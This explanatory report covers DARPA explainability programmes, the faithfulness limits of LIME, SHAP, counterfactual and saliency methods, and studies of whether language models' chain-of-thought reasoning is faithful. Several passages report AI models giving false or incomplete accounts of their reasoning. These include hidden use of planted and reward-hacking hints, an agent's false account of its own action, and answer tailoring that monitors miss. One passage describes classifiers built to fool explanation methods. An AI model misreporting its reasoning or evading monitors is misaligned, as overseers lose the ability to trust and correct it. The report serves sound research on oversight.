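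The score also leaves out competence. An algorithm that shares a medic's priorities but cannot tell who is bleeding would be a poor delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate must weigh an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Trusting an agent with every possible problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs. Turek deliberately left out error rates because AI researchers already used them as grounds for trust. The score was meant to add to evidence of competence and would be misleading without that evidence.

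The score also treats the medic's priorities as the standard, because it measures only how closely an algorithm matches them. If a medic puts their own unit first, an algorithm that does the same scores highly, whether or not either of them should. A casualty who had to wait may want a justification, which a close match with the medic does not provide. DARPA did set aside part of the programme for legal, moral and ethical advice.

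McVay and colleagues suggest that future research could examine whether such systems can help people understand the trade-offs between different courses of action. Such research would bring In the Moment back towards explanation.

### Logic that can be checked

CLARA aims to build assurance into a system's design. It combines machine learning, which is good at recognising patterns, with logical rules, which reach conclusions by steps that a person or a program can check. In a triage system, for example, a neural network might judge from video that a casualty has severe bleeding from a leg, and a written rule might then prescribe a tourniquet for severe bleeding from a limb. Nobody would have to guess how the system got from the bleeding to the tourniquet, because the rule is part of the computation. In this respect the approach resembles MYCIN and the probabilistic logic models that the University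 of Texas at Dallas built for XAI.

The logic cannot verify what the network feeds into it. If the network mistakes a wet trouser leg for blood, the system will derive the wrong treatment through valid steps. A checkable proof also does not show that the rule is medically sound, which was the gap Swartout found in the digitalis program. Combining the two methods therefore narrows the problem of opacity to the network's judgements and the choice of rules. This helps less where the difficulty lies in recognising the situation rather than reasoning about it, as much of it probably does in triage.

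### The return to interpretability

AI Forge originated in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, as partners. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They launched the programme on 1 June with a list of 15 research challenges, five in each area. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says companies have neglected such problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

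In its full list of challenges, DARPA's *AI Forge* report defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. Like XAI, the programme is meant to serve people in particular jobs who have to anticipate when a system will fail. But DARPA now wants a different kind of evidence. XAI's evaluators measured how explanations affected users, whereas in the new report DARPA repeatedly asks for explanations that researchers can verify.

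The first challenge is to find the internal causes of a model's decisions. According to DARPA, many current methods establish only a correlation, that "this feature mattered". DARPA wants to know which mechanisms inside the model cause a decision, how they will behave under stress and how they change while the system is in use. Such a claim can be tested. If a certain part of a network makes it classify a lorry as a missile launcher, then disabling that part should change the classification, and other vehicles that activate it should be misclassified in the same way. The CAMEL experiments began this work during XAI. According to the report, academic work has laid the foundations, and researchers now have to make it work in larger systems and realistic conditions.

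The second challenge covers cases where investigators cannot look inside the model. A system that acts over a long period may fail because of a small error or an unusual input many steps earlier. DARPA wants tools that monitor such a system continuously, keep records that others can verify, and trace a failure to its origin well enough to hold someone accountable.

Both kinds of analysis currently depend on experts studying one model at a time, so the third challenge is to automate them. Software would turn raw model behaviour into explanations suited to each user's job, for text, images, sound and other sensor data. The report warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore calls for continuous checks on the explanations, so that they do not become a means of deception or a new source of error. The danger is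 greater when a fluent language model writes the explanations.

The fourth challenge concerns AI agents, which set goals, make plans, use software tools and update their own memory. With agents, the user asks why the system took a whole sequence of actions, rather than why a model produced one output. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its instructions, DARPA wants interpretability tools to produce testable hypotheses about the cause. One idea is to identify behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or of a particular stage of training.

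The fifth is about how people can evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries beyond human expertise. The report proposes packages of evidence that others can trace and reproduce, and methods for testing whether automated judges are reliable. This is more about checking a model's work than explaining the model. For example, someone can confirm that an experiment replicates without knowing how the AI came to propose it.

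### Where AI Forge stands

Universities do the research in projects called Project Ventures. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for interest. In June the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website a contractor runs for the programme, later gave a first-round limit of $1.5 million and a duration of 12 months. XAI teams had similar yearly budgets but could work for up to four years, so the new teams will have less time for redesigns like Oregon State's.

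Access to models may also limit the work. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes a forum in which AI companies supply computing power and credits for using their most advanced models. Ordinary commercial credits let a researcher send a model questions and read its answers, which would be enough for the second challenge. The first challenge requires access to a model's internal workings, so researchers would need special arrangements with the companies or would have to study models whose weights are public.

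The first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the website then showed no active projects. DARPA appears not to have announced any awards by early December, so there are no results to compare with those of XAI or In the Moment.

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is quite different from the first. The version GovSignals showed in late November has only two challenges on interpretability, which are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. The work on scientific discovery has moved to a new fourth area, AI assurance, and automated explanation no longer has its own challenge. The new list also includes correcting failures once researchers have found their causes, which Gunning had treated as optional when he presented XAI.

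## How do the standard explanation methods work, and how faithful are they?

DARPA's complaint that many methods establish only that "this feature mattered" applies to a handful of techniques that researchers developed in the 2010s. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps score inputs, while counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the output. Each technique measures something slightly different, and many of the failures come from using one to answer a question it doesn't address.

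### LIME

A network that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

Suppose an invented lending model, A, considers two facts about an applicant: whether their income is good and whether their debt is low. It scores an applicant 0.9 with both facts, 0.5 with good income alone, 0.3 with low debt alone and 0.2 with neither. To explain a score of 0.9, LIME first perturbs the applicant, making up variants with one or both facts removed. It then queries the model for the score of each variant. Next it weights the variants by how close they are to the real applicant. Here the applicant might get a weight of 1, the variants with one fact removed a half each,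 and the variant with neither fact a quarter. Finally, LIME fits a simple model to the scores, in which the heavily weighted variants have more influence. The best fit is:

score ≈ 0.07 + 0.5 × good income + 0.3 × low debt

The explanation is that income contributed 0.5 and debt 0.3. In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

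Here f(z) is the original model's score for variant z, and π(z) is the weight given to z, which falls off exponentially with the square of the variant's distance from the real case. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs in the explanation. When there are many inputs, LIME uses a random sample of variants.

Even in this small example, the linear explanation is slightly off, giving the applicant 0.87 instead of 0.9. No weighted sum can match model A exactly, because low debt adds 0.1 to the score of someone with a poor income and 0.4 to the score of someone with a good one. The contributions also depend on how much weight we choose to give each variant. If all four count equally, the contributions become 0.45 and 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful when the model is highly non-linear near the case, and suggest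 measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy score did not reveal this problem, but the words are easy to count once someone has noticed them.

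### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff. Imagine the model learning the inputs one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when the model learns it, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

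The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when the model is given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs there are two orders, so each fraction is a half. In model A, good income adds 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and 0.6 if it comes second (from 0.3 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is 0.45. Low debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

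Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method called SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these rules, as they did when the contributions failed to add up to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values.

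An exact calculation has to consider every set of inputs, more than a million sets for 20 inputs, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. The calculation also requires leaving inputs out, but most models cannot run with a blank. The software usually fills the gap with values from other people in the data, often assuming that the inputs are independent of one another.

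A SHAP explanation depends on the average used for comparison. The bank's formula at the start of this report took half a point off for each credit card, so the applicant lost two points for having four cards. For a formula like this, SHAP multiplies the weight, here −0.5, by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant holds two cards, SHAP gives the four cards a score of −1. If the average applicant holds six, the score is +1, and the cards appear to have helped. Both scores are correct, but an applicant who didn't know the average could easily misread them.

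### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a second lending model, B, agrees with A about applicants who have both facts or neither, but not about the others.

| Favourable facts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good income only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Low debt only | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In B, good income adds 0.45 and low debt adds 0.25, whichever comes first, so an applicant with both has the same Shapley values as in A. Now suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.6, and the applicant takes on a large car loan and no longer has low debt. Under model A they score 0.5 and are refused, while under model B they score 0.65 and are approved. Someone who had seen only the Shapley values could not have predicted the decision. The values correctly divide 0.7 points between the two facts, but because they are averages, they don't show that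 in A the facts add more together than they do separately.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method often used for images, meet both conditions.

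The theorem assumes that the inputs can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the models can behave one way near the case and another way far from it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot, and attributions for linear models do show how they behave. Lending models A and B illustrate the problem, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they have only yes-or-no inputs.

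Under these assumptions, a user who relies on the attribution alone may do no better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by leaving a model unchanged near the applicant and altering it far away, where the baseline cases lie. This lets them give the input any score they like. Income can therefore get the same score in two models even if raising it would raise the output of one and lower the output of the other.

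This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, perhaps because networks trained on tables can be quite simple. No method did much better than chance on images, where each input was a single pixel.

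*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model. The researchers compared each score with the effect of intervening on that feature. The size of the score correlated modestly with the size of the effect (between 0.26 and 0.28), but the direction SHAP indicated had no significant relationship with the direction in which the output moved. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

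### Repairing SHAP

SHAP can also give all the credit to an input that made no difference. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, and all four combinations are equally common. If the first input is "yes", the model outputs 1 whatever the second is. If the first is "no", it outputs 2 when the second is "yes" and −2 when the second is "no". When both inputs are "yes", changing the second would not change the output, but SHAP gives the second all the credit.

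SHAP assigns 0 to the first input and 0.5 to the second. The average output over all four input combinations is 0.5. Learning the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, but learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel out.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) showed in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have misleading SHAP scores, as do some models whose outputs are numbers that vary smoothly. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived cases. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the same researchers proposed a new definition of the scores to remove the flaws, and a practical way to estimate them. Their evidence that it works in practice is still preliminary. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*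 (2026) still lists the flaws of the original scores.

A simpler way to find out what one particular change would do is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many runs it takes. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to any of ten pixels would affect a model's output by more than 1 per cent, detecting such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. The guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, so the method works for a specific question about a few inputs but not for a survey of everything a network does.

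### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method automates the search for a change that would alter the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to inform people about automated decisions without explaining the software's internal logic. For a person with inputs x, the method looks for altered inputs x′ that minimise:

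λ × [f(x′) − target]² + distance(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the person's real data. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then add up the results. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

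They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the law school entrance exam. Even this network had 941 weights. They asked what would have to change for each student to have an average predicted grade. Their first attempts produced absurd answers. Some set a student's race to 0.3, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1, and one raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Restricting race to those two values and using the better measure of distance fixed both problems.

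According to the counterfactual explanation for one Black student, who had scored 28 on the exam, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This showed that the student's race had lowered the prediction. For white students, the same network's explanations mentioned only exam scores. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual can show that race affected a decision, but one that leaves race out cannot show that race had no effect.

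A counterfactual, unlike an attribution, would have distinguished models A and B immediately. But it describes only one point on the other side of the decision boundary, and the method treats inputs as though they could change separately. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more may also lose years of service that counted in their favour. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. A bank may measure 1,000 dollars of debt and six months in a job on one scale, but its data don't show which change a given applicant would find easier.

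### Saliency maps

An image classifier may take hundreds of thousands of numbers as input, so researchers usually display attributions as a picture, called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score for a label and x is the brightness of a pixel. The gradient measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

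A gradient only measures how the network's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. If a network already gives "bird" a score close to the maximum, slightly changing any pixel may have almost no effect, even in the part of the picture that produced the score. To address this, integrated gradients starts from a blank image and gradually turns it into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, which produces sharp pictures that follow the outline of the object.

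A sharp saliency map can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, until nothing the networks had learned remained. A map that depended on what the network had learned should have changed completely. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. A person could still make out the pictured bird in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative scores had lost their relation to the originals almost immediately.

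In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorise each picture's label. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, as though the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using the classifier.

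*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against particular methods by showing that the results of these checks depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, any map is likely to highlight that object, so similar maps from trained and random networks may reflect the picture as much as the method. The original warning about judging maps by eye still stands, because a person who sees one plausible map of a bird cannot tell whether it reflects what the network learned or just the layout of the picture.

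Even an accurate saliency map leaves out most of an explanation, because it shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. Rudin shows maps for two possible labels for a photograph of a dog, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same.

### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which limits how far one can be used to check another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

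Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They measured whether two explanations agreed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. On a network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word was an input. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top words matched in rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels.

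Explanation methods can disagree even when each is working correctly. In model A, LIME gave income 0.5 and SHAP gave it 0.45, and both calculations were correct. But people need a reason to prefer one answer, and most participants in a study by Krishna and colleagues had none. The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know what to do.

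*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Such training might produce simpler models that are easier to explain. Agreement alone would not make the explanations faithful, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

Explanations from the same method can also conflict. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a bank that retrains its model on the same data with a different random starting point. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated in lending data, so a model can rely on either with about equal accuracy. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the reason a lender gives an applicant could depend on the random starting point.

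Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this when inputs are correlated in this way. No ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order all at once. If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, a ranking that always puts one above the other must contradict one of the models. The researchers checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of them.

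Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to less than 1 per cent and gives a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. A tie accurately describes what the data support, but it is less satisfactory for the applicant, because a single model refused the loan and may well have relied on income. The unstable explanation could be more faithful to that decision.

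### Models built to deceive

A company with a discriminatory model might want to hide the discrimination from a regulator. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily a company could do this. Both methods explain a model by querying it with made-up cases, many of which do not resemble real people. A case might combine a teenager's age with a pensioner's work history.

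The researchers built a classifier in three parts. The first made its decisions purely on race or, for loans, on gender. The second ignored these and used a harmless input. The third classified each case as real or made up, then sent real cases to the first part and made-up cases to the second. LIME and SHAP test a model mostly on made-up cases, so they collected most of their evidence from the harmless part, which real people would never encounter.

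Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities and German loan applicants. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the attack displaced race or gender as the top-ranked input, when the harmless part used one input.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 84 |
| Communities | 100 | 100 |
| Loan applicants | 91 | 85 |

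The classifiers designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory model in every test case. Those designed to fool SHAP matched it in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, so designing them to fool SHAP made them somewhat less discriminatory in practice. The attack needs a reasonably good detector, and it was less effective against SHAP when the harmless part used two inputs.

*SHLIME* (2025) describes an attempt to defend both methods. A regulator with real cases could also catch this trick by comparing decisions about people of different races, because the detector would classify those cases as real. Such an audit of outcomes would not require explaining any single decision.

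### Rudin's alternative

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and that institutions should stop trying to repair these methods where decisions have serious consequences. She suggests calling their output "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The inventors of the methods accept Rudin's premise. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They disagree with Rudin about whether society needs the complicated models at all.

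Rudin's main evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. An algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence replacement rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, this rule's rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

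CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest sum of its error rate and a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which is one reason people use neural networks instead. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when a mistake could keep somebody in prison.

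FICO's 2018 competition on loan defaults provides similar evidence. Entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin, whose team won a prize with an interpretable model, reports that such models performed just as well as black boxes on the data. She suggests that the trade-off in DARPA's graph doesn't hold for data of this kind because many different models are almost equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

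Caraker and colleagues use this same fact to prove that rankings are unstable, so the problem also affects interpretable models. A bank could have two equally accurate short formulas, one based on income and the other on debt, and its choice between them would determine who got a loan. Each formula would explain its own decisions perfectly, but the bank would still have to justify choosing it. If both formulas were written down, everyone could at least see that the bank had made a choice.

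The usual reply to Rudin is that short formulas work for tables of meaningful facts but not for images, language or agents. Her partial answer for images is a network, built by her colleagues, that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a clay-coloured sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not post hoc. However, the network learned what counts as similar, and a person looking at two matched patches has to guess whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as faithful maps should.

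Rudin does not offer an interpretable model for language. Her technical proposals cover rule lists, scoring systems and image classifiers, and she accepts that some applications may need a complete black box, though she had not met a high-stakes one that did. Rules for tabular data refer to fixed columns, which sentences don't have, and the importance of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it. Agents are harder still because they make a long series of decisions, each affected by the ones before. Nobody has written a model that handles language or agent tasks well and that a person could step through in reasonable time, as Lipton's test requires.

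The reply is therefore right about the limits of interpretable models, but it doesn't make the standard explanations more faithful, and they also do worst on data that isn't in tables. Rudin describes a choice between a faithful simple model and an unreliable explanation of a complicated one. A bank with a table of applicants has that choice, but no simple model can yet replace a language model.

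## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

If a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, an officer can ask it "why did you refuse this one?" and get a fluent reply. MYCIN answered such questions by putting its own rules into English, but a language model has no written rules to translate. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text so far. The officer's question is added to that text and the network runs again, so the reply is a second output, not a record of how the network produced the first.

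When a language model is asked why it refused an application, its reply could be accurate, because the model can draw on values it computed while processing the application. But it has also learned from human writing how people explain refusals, so it can give a convincing reason whether or not it is the right one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had given a false account of its own action.

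A chain of thought looks more trustworthy than an explanation written after the answer. The model continues from that text, so the reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer. But something else in the input may already have determined the answer, and the reasoning may then only justify it.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the real reason for a model's answer, so they plant one:

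1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches on 40 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, it scores 25 per cent.

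Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model several worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The model then tended to choose (A) on a new question, and it justified that choice without mentioning the pattern.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models on tasks where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use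 the hints, but their reasoning generally mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning for each one acknowledged the hint, and the scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with its score. The kind of hint mattered more:

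| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

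The result in the first row may be too pessimistic. That hint changed only about one answer in nine, and adding any text to a hard question can change a model's answer. If a model gave the hinted answer by chance, the test would count its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. Under a second scoring method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Reasoning can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent analysis. These scores are therefore useful for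 comparing models within one study, but they don't give the probability that a particular explanation is true.

Many users never see the reasoning. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

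### Hints that arrive in the post

In ordinary use, questions don't come with the answer included, but an AI agent preparing a loan recommendation might open the loan officer's emails and find the officer's opinions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 recent models in situations like this. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

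The researchers looked only at cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. With the cue, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the cue was delivered. They then checked whether the reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer, a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue. In all 15 models, such statements were less common when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another.

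Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. Gema and colleagues also asked two other AI models to detect tailored answers. Access to the reasoning detectably helped the newer one only when the preference had appeared in the user's message. The written reasoning was therefore least useful in the situation most like an agent's normal work.

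Models can also give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning when nobody has planted anything in the prompt to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models for contradictions, such as answering yes to two questions that cannot both have that answer and giving a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still gave some unfaithful accounts.

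### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. An explanation that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it includes. A network combines a huge number of influences at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out.

When researchers ran the hint test on three small models, it classified at least 80 per cent of the explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings, more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. It could also carry the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that a professor favours option C might lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then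 lead it to choose C.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But if each attempt had only a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 88 per cent of the time, and a user who read a single explanation would usually not see the professor mentioned. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in data tags or visual markings, so incompleteness explains those omissions less easily.

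Whether an omission matters depends on what is missing. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that gives a woman accurate advice but doesn't tell her that the model would have approved a man. That explanation would be inadequate even if the bank said it was incomplete.

### When the model needs to write

The hint test may also make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a hint lets the model answer without working anything out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that the model may need the text on harder tasks. A standard language model passes values through a fixed number of layers before producing the next token, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Results from the last layers can return to the first only as written tokens, so a long enough calculation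 has to use the text as working memory, where people can read it.

This argument is most helpful for monitoring long, complicated activities, such as an agent planning an attack on a computer system, and less helpful for a loan decision. A network could probably combine an applicant's income, debts and name without writing anything down, so its written reasoning could include the income and debts but omit the name.

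In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and paraphrased it to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could more often reach the answer without writing out the steps.

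*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar test to individual steps in the reasoning of 16 models. A step is necessary if the model's answer depends on it. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. OpenAI trained its o4-mini model to reason by rewarding successful results. In that model, between 74 and 88 per cent of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24 per cent were necessary on medical questions. Even if every step is necessary, the reasoning may be incomplete, because the answer can also depend on something the model never mentions.

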